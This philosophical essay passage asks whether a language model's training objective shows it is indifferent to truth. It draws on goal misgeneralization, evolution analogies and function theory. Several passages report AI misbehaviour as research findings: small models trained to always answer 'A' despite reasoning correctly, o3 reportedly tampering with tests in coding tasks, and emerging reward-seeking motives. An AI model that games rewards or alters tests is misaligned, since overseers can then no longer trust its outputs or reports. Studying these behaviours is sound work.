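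The charge of genetic fallacy does not undermine the weak inference. The politician's study was good evidence about her motives, and a plausibility objective could be good evidence about a network's learned dispositions. Such evidence is defeasible, meaning that further evidence can outweigh it. It is hard to say how much weight the training objective deserves at the start, because nobody has a large sample of language models already sorted into the indifferent and the truth-sensitive, whereas the proportion of white marbles in McBrayer's urn is known.

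An illustrative calculation shows how the weak inference would combine with other evidence. All of its figures are invented. Suppose that a system trained on a plausibility objective has an 80% chance of being indifferent to truth and a 20% chance of being truth-sensitive, and ignore the possibility that it is merely ignorant. Suppose also that researchers have a test that 90% of truth-sensitive systems pass and 20% of indifferent ones pass by luck or by some trick. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are indifferent and 160 of those pass. The other 200 are truth-sensitive and 180 of those pass. So 340 systems pass, and 160 of them are indifferent:

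P(indifferent, given a pass) = 160 / 340 ≈ 47%

Passing the test once lowers the chance that a system is indifferent from 80% to about 47%, which is still close to even. Failing it would raise the chance to about 97%, because 640 of the 660 systems that fail are indifferent. If a second test had the same pass rates and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, a system that passed both would have about a 16% chance of being indifferent. Passing a third such test would lower the chance to about 4%.

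The starting figure matters less as evidence accumulates. Someone who began with a 50% chance of indifference would reach about 1% after three passes, not far from the 4% of the person who began at 80%. But someone who begins at 100% will stay there however many tests the network passes, as long as the pass rates are above zero. Anyone who makes the strong inference is in this position, since she treats the training objective as settling the question before anyone has tested the network.

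### When the origin stops mattering

Kekulé's later experiments made his dream irrelevant to whether he was right about the structure of benzene. Before he did them, the dream was the only support for his idea, and a colleague would have been right to doubt the idea for that reason. Direct evidence about a network can make its training irrelevant in the same way. Two networks with the same architecture and exactly the same weights give the same probabilities to every continuation of every text, whatever procedure produced those weights. They can't differ in whether their internal states track the truth or whether their output is sensitive to it. Someone who fully understood how a network computed its answers would learn nothing more about either from its training objective.

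Nobody understands a large network that well. Researchers have test results and partial descriptions of some internal mechanisms. Because this evidence is incomplete, the network's origin is still relevant, as the 80% was in the calculation.

A model's origin can also affect how much evidence a test result provides. McBrayer describes a driver who believes that her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". A friend then discovers that the wire between the tank and the gauge has been cut. The driver has lost her reason for thinking the tank full, though she hasn't learned that it is empty. Similarly, if developers trained a model on the questions that a tester later asks, an indifferent model could pass from memory. Suppose that this raised the pass rate of indifferent systems in the example from 20% to 80%. Then 640 indifferent systems would pass along with the 180 truth-sensitive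 ones, and a pass would lower the chance of indifference only from 80% to about 78%. The model's training history would undermine the evidence in its favour, and pointing this out would not commit the genetic fallacy.

### Agents that learned something other than what earned the reward

Experiments on simpler systems show that training can produce behaviour that doesn't match the training objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still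 avoiding obstacles skilfully.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting, and that its behaviour there be easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a mechanism with no goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would meet only the first condition. The CoinRun agents behaved as though their goal were to move right, which had earned the same reward as going for the coin during training.

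In another of their experiments, an agent learned to pursue a means to the rewarded goal in place of the goal itself. The agent moved through a maze, earned a reward for each chest it opened, and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up a key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. If tracking the truth helps a network predict text, this result suggests that training could lead the network to track the truth even where doing so no longer helps. We can't infer from the experiment how likely that is in a language model.

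Training a language model on multiple-choice questions whose answer is always A is analogous to CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to reward small language models for picking the correct one. The correct option was in a random position in one version of the training and always in position A in the other. Every answer marked correct was correct, so the reward was accurate in both versions. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. After training with random positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 33% of the time and got 67% of the answers right. After training with the correct option always in position A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right,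 about what guessing would achieve.

Some of the models still worked out the right number in their written steps but then chose A, in one case after explicitly rejecting it. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened in 19% of answers when measured by the last number in the reasoning, and in 66% when judged by a second language model. Even the lower figure shows that a network can compute the right answer without its choice depending on it. The reward depended only on the chosen option and the format of the response, so training did not favour agreement between the reasoning and the choice.

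The larger Qwen models had the same reward and questions as the small ones, but they mostly didn't learn the shortcut and remained accurate on the shuffled test. This is a counterexample to the strong inference, because an objective can't entail a disposition that only some of the networks trained on it acquire. The result also counts against inferring concern for truth from a reward for correct answers, since the small models had that reward and learned to ignore the question.

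*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for a system that judges whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system might learn to predict either which code is correct or what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only on code that would fool the engineer. Similarly, a language model might learn to say what is true or to say what an informed rater would accept.

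The objective is still informative. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was placed. The form of the objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual aim of maximizing average reward with minimizing an agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score. It proves that misgeneralization can occur under the first aim but not the second, and finds that training methods based on the second are more robust in practice, though not perfect. So someone who knows both the objective and the training data can say something about what a network probably learned, but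 not yet with much precision. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents that first learn to pursue one or two objects and then have to choose between a pair, states that researchers lack a predictive understanding of how such preferences arise.

### Could reward become the goal?

A CoinRun agent runs past the coin, the only thing that has ever earned it a reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that we shouldn't expect reward to become a trained agent's goal. He treats reward as something that shapes a network during training, much as a chisel shapes stone. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If such an agent had been trained with rewards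 for eating pizza, it would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating it. Turner argues that training doesn't produce reward optimizers by default. A later note limits the argument to a family of methods that includes PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agents.

Another forum essay, *Two notions of a goal*, helps explain why people disagree about this. "Goal" can mean a success metric, used to score results during learning, or a target state, which an agent acts to bring about. After training ends, only the second kind of goal still affects what the agent does. "Its goal is to produce convincing text" may therefore be true of ChatGPT in the first sense but false in the second.

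The best objection to Turner is that training by reward can produce a network that does pursue reward. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that this is true of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Suppose that developers train a network on thousands of tasks with different graders, some of whom want short answers while others want long ones. Many separate habits would earn a fair amount of reward, but a general procedure for working out what the current grader wants and supplying it could earn more, and it would carry over to new tasks. Training would then tend to strengthen that procedure.

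Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking have begun to appear. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* thinks OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task" in some coding contexts, in a sense of "task" that can include tampering with the tests, but probably wouldn't seize control of its own reward if it could. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to measure reward-seeking in a trained model. Such measurements are the right kind of evidence, because neither side can settle the matter by describing how training works. Turner's view that reward won't become the goal is also a defeasible inference from a network's origin.

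The objection matters here because reward-seeking would support much of what Hicks and his colleagues claim. A network that had learned to seek its graders' approval would produce true statements when the graders could check them and whatever sounded best when they couldn't, much as Frankfurt's bullshitter does. But the case against that network would rest on evidence of what it had learned, so it would not extend to networks that had the same training objective but had learned something else.

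### What a designed thing is for

Hicks and his colleagues could also reply that they never inferred ChatGPT's present character from its past, because a designed thing's origin is part of what makes it the thing it is. A smoke alarm with a dead battery is still for detecting smoke, and we know this from why somebody made it. Klement allows for something similar when he points out that, on many theories of meaning, a word's causal history partly determines what it means. If ChatGPT's function also depends on its history, it is not a fallacy to cite its design when saying that it is for producing convincing text.

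The reply works for claims about function, if the designers did build ChatGPT for that purpose, but not for claims about what the network's output depends on. Suppose a theatre asks a carpenter for a barometer that will look convincing from the front row, and he finds that the cheapest way to get a realistic needle is to buy a working barometer. Its function in the play is to look convincing, and nobody involved cares whether it is accurate. But its needle still moves with the air pressure, so an actor could sensibly use it to decide whether to take an umbrella.

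The carpenter at least knew that he was putting in a working mechanism. The engineers who train a language model choose an objective and a body of text, and gradient descent sets the weights. The engineers' purposes may determine what the whole product is for, but it is much less clear what determines the function of a mechanism inside it that none of them designed or knew about.

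## The comparison with natural selection and the function of trained parts

Natural selection favoured traits that helped people's ancestors leave descendants, but people do not pursue reproduction in everything they do. They write operas, study dinosaurs and sometimes take vows of celibacy. According to the parity argument, training a language model to predict text likewise need not make it pursue prediction in everything it does.

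*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a version that explicitly includes next-word prediction. Gradient descent can produce a network that itself searches for good answers, for example by planning. Such a network may have its own objective, which has to agree with the loss only on the training data.

Hicks and his colleagues infer ChatGPT's aim from what its training rewarded, and its indifference to truth from that aim. The parity argument challenges only the first inference. If it succeeds, a network may aim at something other than plausible text, or at nothing, but we would still need a separate reason to think it cares about truth.

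### Executing adaptations

The biological half of the argument comes from evolutionary psychology. An adaptation is a feature, such as an eye, that exists because it gave its bearers an advantage over the alternatives. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that organisms execute their adaptations rather than maximize their fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on inherited features through their own offspring and those of their relatives. Selection built mechanisms over many generations, and those mechanisms, together with an individual's surroundings, produce her behaviour. Selection can't adjust that behaviour to the particular situation she is in.

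Tooby and Cosmides imagine an observer who sees Susan salting her eggs and asks how this increases her fitness. They think the observer should instead ask what mechanisms for liking salt people have inherited, if any, and how those mechanisms suited the need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene. Some inherited mechanisms probably do work through goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expect these to be goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant", not "maximize your fitness".

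The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the distinction in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories, and the same taste now leads their descendants to ice cream. Yudkowsky also warns against looking for a designer's purpose inside the thing designed. The designer of a Phillips screwdriver meant it to turn screws, but it won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because that purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the metal.

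A chatbot has a loss to lower only during training. When it names the capital of France in ordinary use, the answer comes from whatever mechanisms training left in the weights. Asking how that answer lowers its loss is like asking how Susan raises her evolutionary fitness with salt. The distinction between training and use doesn't tell us what the mechanisms are. They might respond to facts about France or only to the way people write about it.

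### Alexander's levels

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the comparison to argue against the view that language models are just next-token predictors. He likens this to calling people "just survival-and-reproduction machines". In some sense they are, since human faculties exist because of their effects on survival and reproduction. But a girl working out a sum is doing arithmetic, not thinking about sex or reasoning that the right answer leads to good grades, a good job and eventually children.

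Alexander fits this into a scheme of nested processes, each of which shapes the next. For people, the outermost process is evolution. The genome has no room for everything a person needs to know, such as her mother's face or the words of her language, so evolution produced brains that learn. Alexander thinks the most powerful way they learn is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. For AI systems, the outermost process is a company trying to make a profit, and next-token prediction is the learning process inside it. In both cases, learning builds up knowledge and methods, such as facts about tigers or the steps of addition. These run on low-level machinery that neither people nor models can report on.

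Alexander admits that the simple analogy is "slightly off", because it compares reproduction, which belongs to the outermost process, with next-token prediction, which belongs to the learning process within it. He keeps the analogy as a teaching tool, since he suspects that the people he is answering haven't yet learned that human brains are predictors too.

If we match the levels properly, reproduction corresponds to profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of its own senses. The first comparison shows only that a chatbot need not be thinking about its maker's revenue, and hardly anyone has claimed that it is. The second is more relevant to language models because it compares two learning objectives. People don't seem to pursue sensory prediction for its own sake either. Someone who wanted only to predict her sensations could sit in a dark, quiet room, but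 people pay to see detective films, which are hard to predict.

It also has weaker support. It is well established that natural selection shaped people, but researchers still dispute how much of human learning predictive coding explains, and Alexander calls its likeness to next-token prediction close but not exact. The brain also has hunger, pain and pleasure, which may be where people's other interests come from. A network in pretraining has only its loss, so if it came to care about anything, that would have to come from mechanisms that lowered the loss or from their side effects.

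Alexander gives one example of such a mechanism. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line will break on a page of text. A line break is itself a token, so this is next-token prediction, but it is hard to do without knowing how far along the line one is. The researchers found that the network tracks the number of characters in the current line. It represents the count as a position along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates such curves to compare the count with the length of a full line. The training objective includes no instruction to count characters or to use curves. However, the character count is a fact about the text on the page, not about anything the text describes.

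### Where gradient descent differs from natural selection

Many published criticisms of the comparison are replies to a different argument. Some writers on AI risk hold that because people did not adopt the "goal" of evolution, AI systems will not adopt the goals that developers train them for. The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates this as the claim that evolution is like a loss function that people don't want to minimize, so AI systems won't want to minimize theirs either. This argument has a stronger conclusion than the parity argument but the same structure, so doubts about how closely training resembles evolution apply to both.

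One doubt about the comparison is that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome affects what a person wants only by building a brain that then learns. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls this a "genomic bottleneck", because every generation starts from a single cell that carries relatively little information for building the circuits behind behaviour. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably specify an adult who, whatever her upbringing, wants a highly abstract goal, so evolution's failure to produce one means little. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it directly adjusts the weights that compute the network's output.

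The amount of selection may also matter. *Scheming AIs* (2023) imagines freezing human technology and letting evolution run for a vastly longer time. If we expect the people who came to dominate to value genetic fitness itself, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible, we should suspect that people's interests vary today partly because there has been too little selection. *Scheming AIs* adds that evolution would resemble machine learning more closely if it selected directly among whole brains that already had the concept of genetic fitness. Ancestral humans had no such concept, so selection could not favour those who cared about it.

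Learning within a lifetime complicates the comparison further. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits remains. In training, every step adds to the same weights. Pope was criticizing a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, but the observation also applies to motives, because people acquire most of their particular interests by learning.

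Steve Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes both evolution and machine learning as an outer algorithm that edits an inner one. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the learning procedure, and the inner one chooses moves based on the screen. In evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection, and the inner one is the brain's algorithm. But the brain's algorithm also learns, so a person's adult interests are two steps away from selection, whereas a network's dispositions are one step away from the loss.

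We could therefore compare training with upbringing instead. Suppose a boy's parents praise him whenever he practises the piano. He may come to love music and keep playing after his parents have died, or he may come to love praise and give up the piano for something that earns more of it. Since upbringing can lead to either outcome, it shows that a reward need not become the learner's goal, but it gives us less reason than evolution does to expect that it won't.

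Gradient descent also calculates its changes, whereas evolution produces random variations and keeps those that reproduce. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that we can still see training as selection, in which the network's random initial weights supply the variation and gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns among them. On this view, though, variation arises only at the start of training and is not renewed.

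I don't think this difference matters much to the parity argument.

Natural selection and training both respond to effects and not to the reasons behind them. Having the right motives did not give an ancestor more descendants if her behaviour was the same, just as predicting a word in the right way does not give a network a lower loss.

A more serious difference is how closely the score is tied to the behaviour. A woman's reproductive success depends on decades of her life, and a single remark at breakfast has no measurable effect on it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, describes evolution as a slow process that trains a faster one. Reproductive success is the real measure, but the organism learns from quick signals that can be misleading, as the taste of sugar now is. In pretraining, the loss is itself a quick signal, calculated at every token directly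 from the probabilities the network produces. Tooby and Cosmides also think that no computational system could have maximizing its fitness as a goal. This part of their explanation doesn't carry over, because a network demonstrably can produce probabilities for the next token.

One difference between training and natural selection favours Hicks and his colleagues. A pretrained network is always predicting text, whereas people reproduce only occasionally, and on text like its training data the network has little room to do anything else. But the loss closely constrains only the network's output. Networks with quite different internal mechanisms could give nearly the same probabilities, and some of those mechanisms might depend on facts about the world. The output may also fit the loss less closely in a chatbot's conversations, which can be unlike anything in the corpus.

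Despite its objections, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak conclusion that if a process picks things that meet some criterion, and the result has goals, those goals need not be to meet the criterion as well as possible. Evolution provides one exception to the general principle that a selected or trained thing must aim at whatever the process favoured. That is enough to refute the principle, but it is very little evidence about how likely a language model is to be another exception.

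Critics disagree about whether to keep using the comparison. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if we threw out every precedent whose mechanism we understood and which didn't directly apply to AI, we would have few left. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies in effect that precedents lose their value once better evidence arrives, just as nobody estimates the casualties of a war in progress from the average of past wars. A commenter on the essay adds that the underlying point doesn't depend on evolution, because we can't tell from a low loss how a system with many parameters achieved it. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a closer precedent than any animal, since gradient descent trained them.

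### What a part is for

Hicks and his colleagues can also use the comparison to support their own view. They describe ChatGPT's training as "quite similar to artificial selection" and hold that selection processes have the same sort of directedness as human intentions. If they are right, a network's history of selection is both evidence of its goals and part of what makes them its goals, so appealing to that history would not commit the genetic fallacy.

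The idea comes from the theory of selected functions, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but only pumping is its function. According to the theory, this is because selection kept hearts for pumping, which helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, and not for the noise. Similarly, Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that a feature is an adaptation only if its advantage over its alternatives played a significant part in producing it. It isn't enough that its owners happened to have many children.

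A selected function also sets a standard that a part can fail to meet. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. Millikan and Neander both used this idea to explain how a mental state can be mistaken. If a state has the function of corresponding to something in the world, it is defective when it doesn't correspond, much like a heart that can't pump.

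It is more informative to identify the function of each part of the body with its own contribution to reproduction than with reproduction itself. The heart's function is then to pump, even though pumping helped ancestral hearts to persist only because it led to reproduction. If the heart's function were reproduction, the eye and the liver would have the same function, and we couldn't explain what is wrong with a heart that doesn't pump. Tooby and Cosmides take this view of psychological adaptations. They say that successful reproduction requires a network of subsidiary tasks, and that people have adaptations for learning a language, reading an opponent's body language and modelling where nearby objects are. The function of a mechanism that models nearby objects is to get their positions right, even though selection favoured it because its owners left more descendants.

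The same reasoning applies to parts of a trained network. Claude's character-counting mechanism exists because it improved the prediction of line breaks, so on this theory its function is to count characters. If training kept a circuit in another network because tracking facts about geography improved predictions, the circuit's function could be to track those facts. Whether training for prediction favours such circuits is a separate question, but a plausibility objective doesn't prevent them from having this function.

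Artificial selection works the same way. A pigeon breeder may want only prize money. He breeds from the birds that get home fastest, and over many generations he improves whatever mechanism pigeons use to find their way home. The function of that mechanism is still to find home, even though the breeder's motive was money.

This is a problem for Hicks and his colleagues, who also say that language models are not designed to represent the world at all. If "designed" refers only to what the engineers intended, it excludes the goals that selection is supposed to confer. But if it includes whatever training selected for, we can't tell whether a network has parts for representing the world without finding out what its parts do and why training kept them.

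They could answer that ChatGPT might contain mechanisms for tracking facts and still have the overall function of passing for a normal speaker, just as Frankfurt's bullshitter watches the facts that could expose him. This position is consistent, but on the selected-function theory, the overall function also depends on what training favoured. Pretraining favoured accurate prediction of documents, whether or not they were convincing. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature" as an example of an evasive reply. Later training that encourages a model to talk like this is hardly selecting it to pass as a person.

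### Is training a kind of selection?

A strict reading of the theory might deny that gradient descent confers any functions. Hearts have their function because animals with better hearts left more offspring than those with worse ones, but a network in training has no offspring or rivals.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) find a deep formal connection between natural selection and a simple form of reinforcement learning. In this form of learning, a learner chooses at random among several responses, each with a probability proportional to its weight. When a response succeeds, its weight goes up. This becomes a model of evolution if we treat the weights as the proportions of a population that give each response, and success as the number of offspring.

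Suppose half of a population gives response A and half gives response B, and individuals of type A leave three times as many offspring as those of type B. After one generation the ratio of A to B is 3 to 1, so A makes up 75% of the population. After two it is 9 to 1, or 90%. A single learner who starts with equal weights on A and B and triples the weight of A after each round will choose A with the same probabilities, 75% and then 90%, although nothing reproduces.

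Pretraining doesn't quite fit this model, because the network doesn't try out tokens at random and get a reward for the successful ones. Reinforcement learning on a chatbot's responses is closer, since the chatbot generates responses and training makes those that score well more likely.

Still, pretraining has something like the competition that the theory requires. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A mechanism that doesn't affect the loss will then tend to fade, while gradient updates repeatedly counteract the decay of one that lowers the loss. The useful mechanism persists because of what it does, and the theory relies on the same fact about hearts.

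Someone may reasonably object that a loose likeness to natural selection is not enough to give trained circuits selected functions. But then ChatGPT as a whole has no selected function either, and Hicks and his colleagues can't use its training to argue that it has the goals of a hard bullshitter. If the likeness is enough to give the whole network a function, it should be enough for the parts too.

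Even if a circuit has a function, it can be hard to say exactly what that function is. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their natural surroundings are usually insects. A frog will also snap at a pellet that someone rolls past it. On Millikan's view, the frog's visual state is supposed to indicate food, so the frog has made a mistake about the pellet. On Neander's view, the state is supposed to indicate something small, dark and moving, which the pellet is. Selection history doesn't obviously favor either view, because the insects that fed ancestral frogs were both food and small, dark, moving things.

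The same problem arises for a network that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The function of the responsible circuit might be to track which city is the capital, or which city reference books call the capital. In most of the training text, these are the same city. If every reference book were wrong, the circuit would be defective only if its function were to track the actual capital.

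### Play-Doh and WD-40

Functions can also change. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for that purpose by adding colours and moulds. It is now a toy, rather than a wallpaper cleaner that people play with.

They contrast this with WD-40, whose name refers to its original purpose of displacing water. Many people use it to lubricate hinges and remove rust, and it works well. But Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at these jobs. They conclude that it is still just a water displacer, because a thing gains a new function only if someone develops it further in light of its new use.

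They argue that language models are more like Play-Doh. We call a pretrained model a next-token predictor, rather than just a number multiplier, because training optimized it for predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, we should call a chatbot a question answerer or an adviser if later training optimized it for answering questions or giving advice. They also compare a model trained on baseball with one trained on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only one of them knows how to whisk an egg. A critic could reply that the difference in training text explains this. But the model no longer has that text when it answers, so a full explanation would also have to mention what the model retained from it.

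This helps defenders of chatbots less than it seems to. Grzankowski and colleagues mention training a system to answer questions to a user's satisfaction and to be agreeable in tone. A chatbot trained only in these ways would have the function of satisfying people or being agreeable, which may or may not involve telling them the truth. Their standard also weakens the description of ChatGPT as a "bullshit machine". Using ChatGPT to fake essays, like spraying WD-40 on a hinge, doesn't give the product a new function unless its developers then adapt it to that use.

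### Truth as a standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the internal states of a language model can have the function of being true, which they think is part of what makes a state a belief. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but believing it is a defect, even if the belief makes you a more confident cook. Carrying information is not enough to make a state a belief, since tracks in the snow also carry information about the local wildlife.

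They grant, for the sake of argument, that a pretrained model's internal states represent the world, but they still doubt that any of them are beliefs. The model's task is to capture the probabilities in its training text, and its internal states are supposed to contribute to that. It might do this by building a model of the world, and an accurate one would probably help. But if a simpler, inaccurate one captured the text better, the language model would be doing what it was supposed to do by using it. Its standard of correctness is how well it learns the data, not whether it represents the world truly.

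This argument is hard to reconcile with the usual view that hearts are for pumping blood. Selection favoured hearts because they helped their owners to reproduce, but a heart that did this without pumping wouldn't be doing what hearts are for. The argument would also cast doubt on whether human beliefs are supposed to be true. Selection favoured human brains because they helped people to reproduce, and a false belief can sometimes do that better than a true one. If we can still say that human beliefs are supposed to be true, because belief-forming mechanisms usually helped by producing true beliefs, then we can say the same of a network's internal states wherever they lowered the loss by being accurate.

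Hofweber and colleagues could reply that this condition may not hold. Only pumping would have kept our ancestors' blood moving, whereas a network might have many ways to predict a sentence, only some of which require representing the world accurately. The reply is fair, but it implies that the function of a pretrained network's states depends on how they actually helped with prediction, which we can't determine just by noting that prediction was the objective.

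They are more optimistic about models with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters can reward a model for being truthful as well as for being helpful or concise. Training can then select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, so that truth becomes part of what those states are supposed to achieve. Connecting a model to a camera might have a similar effect if its internal states then respond to what the camera records.

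A developer could also pretrain a model on text chosen for being true. Hofweber and colleagues think the model's states might then have the function of being true, but would not have it merely because a corpus happened to consist mostly of true sentences. This is awkward for anyone interested in how a network works, because two developers could train identical networks on the same true sentences, one having chosen them for accuracy and the other because they were cheap. Only the first network would have states that were supposed to be true.

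The function of a state also affects which other standards apply to it. Text from the web contradicts itself, so Hofweber and colleagues see no reason why a network that is only supposed to model such text should be consistent. But people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness is closer to their situation, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

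Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim, if it believes anything. They ask it whether the claim is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways in which it might agree, and do the same for all the ways in which it might disagree. Its degree of belief is then

agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

If a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to changing the subject, the result is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Dividing by this sum keeps evasive replies from counting as doubt. But the measure gives a number for both pretrained and fine-tuned models, so we can't use it to determine whether truth is the standard for the states behind the number.

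Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may not connect a model to the truth closely enough, because raters reward what they believe to be true. The rater's opinion plays the same role here as the small dark thing in the frog example. They note that a camera also conveys only how things appear, and that philosophers have long raised the same worry about human perception. If this worry disqualified language models, it might disqualify people too.

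A state can also have the function of being true and still be false most of the time. Millikan's standard example is the sperm cell, whose function is to fertilize an egg, although nearly all sperm cells fail. Fine-tuning might therefore give a network states whose function is to be true without making them reliable.

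## Evolutionary debunking arguments and the reliability of belief

Natural selection shaped people's capacity to form beliefs as well as their motives, and a false belief can help someone leave descendants. Philosophers have used this point to argue against belief in God, against objective moral facts and against the idea that we see the world roughly as it is. These evolutionary debunking arguments resemble the one that Hicks and his colleagues make about ChatGPT, since both begin with a process that rewarded something other than truth. But debunking arguments are about whether beliefs are trustworthy, and someone with untrustworthy beliefs may still care a great deal about the truth.

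### Causes that leave no room for the truth

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, puts the argument in one line: you believe what you do only because you evolved to, so you aren't justified in believing it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, separates its parts:

1. Causal premise: a process X explains why someone believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is off-track, meaning that it does not track the truth.
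3. Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

The simplest off-track process is flipping a coin to decide what to believe, but most others are less random. Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would have thought so if he had done the opposite. On some theories of justification, her belief is justified as long as she doesn't know about her bias. But Kahane holds that on any plausible theory she loses her justification once someone points out the bias to her. This information is an undermining defeater, which takes away her reason for the belief, as the news of the cut wire did for McBrayer's driver.

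The causal premise requires more than showing that a belief has a cause unrelated to its truth, because every belief has some causes like that. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane also discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. The disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had good reason to believe, or it might have made him look for reasons and find good ones, which then sustained his belief. Debunking the belief requires showing that the disease explains it in a way that rules out any process that tracks the truth.

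Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone is not justified in believing p. It does not show that p is false or give her any justification for believing the opposite. Both sides of a dispute may hold their views for debunkable reasons. Debunking arguments can also appeal to explanations of belief other than evolution. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman finds them in debates about colour, free will, mathematics, time and many other subjects.

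In ethics, writers have mostly used evolutionary debunking arguments against particular intuitions. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that we evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters because it is ancient, but not to indirect killing, which is too recent. He and Peter Singer conclude that the intuition against pushing has no authority, and they take this to favour utilitarianism. Kahane replies that the argument is hard to confine to the intuitions they reject. Greene argues that we neglect distant children only because our ancestors never dealt with distant people. An egoist could answer that we help nearby children only because our ancestors evolved to be sensitive to their plight. The evolutionary explanation doesn't settle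 whether we should extend our concern to everyone or give it up.

### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extends the worry to every belief that a person has. His argument uses three claims. N is naturalism, which Plantinga, in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, a lecture outline, describes as "the theistic picture minus God". E is the claim that human cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reason, evolved in the way that current evolutionary theory describes. R, as *Naturalism and Darwin's Doubt* defines it, is the claim that these faculties generally produce true beliefs. Plantinga is interested in the conditional probability

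P(R | N & E)

which is the probability that our faculties are reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, lays out the rest of the argument. This probability is either low or inscrutable, meaning that we can't tell what it is. Anyone who accepts both N and E therefore has a defeater for R, and nothing defeats that defeater. But if she can't trust her faculties, she has a defeater for everything they lead her to believe, and this includes naturalism. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga calls the combination of N and E self-defeating. This isn't an argument that evolution did not happen. Someone who thinks that God intended people to have knowledge can accept evolution and still expect R to be true.

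The probability is supposed to be low because selection acts on what animals do, and different sets of beliefs can lead to the same action. Suppose an early human runs from leopards because she thinks they are challenging her to a race, and she loves racing. She escapes as often as a neighbour who runs because she thinks leopards are dangerous, so selection doesn't favour either of them in these encounters.

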